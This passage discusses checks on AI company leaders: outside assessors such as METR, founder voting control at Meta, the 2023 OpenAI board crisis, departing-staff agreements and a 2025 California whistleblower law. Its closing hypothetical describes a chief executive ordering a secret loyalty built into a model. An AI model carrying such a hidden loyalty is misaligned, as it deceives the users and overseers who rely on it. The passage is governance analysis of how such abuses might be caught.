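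Outside assessors help people notice and report faults, and the public may trust them more than it trusts a company. But they can't order a company to stop training a model, whereas bank supervisors have legal powers to enforce their decisions. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and that its staff have close social ties to people in the industry. METR's public disagreement suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but fixing its lack of authority would still require a law or a binding contract.

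### Who can overrule an AI company's leader

If a company's leader ignores an assessor's warning, the board or the shareholders may be able to replace him. At Meta, which develops AI, they can't replace Mark Zuckerberg, who owns less than a fifth of the company but holds most of the voting power because his shares carry extra votes. Such control could let a founder spend money on safety when investors would rather have profits, but it also means that no investor can make him do so.

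A board with the formal power to dismiss a leader may not be able to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees had the kind of leverage at issue in the argument from dispensable people, but used it to bring a leader back. If AI had done their jobs, the board's decision might have stood. Replacing staff with AI therefore strengthens whoever has formal control, whether that is an independent board or a founder whom nobody can dismiss.

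Employees also need to be free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened those who refused with the loss of shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

California passed a law in 2025 that forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. Developers must also let those employees report anonymously within the company. This protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and the law defines a catastrophe mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage.

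Suppose an engineer discovers that the chief executive has ordered a secret loyalty to be built into a model. He isn't a safety specialist, and nobody has died, so he might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. An AI system doing his job would report the order only if someone had trained it to, and the report would help only if it reached somebody other than the chief executive.
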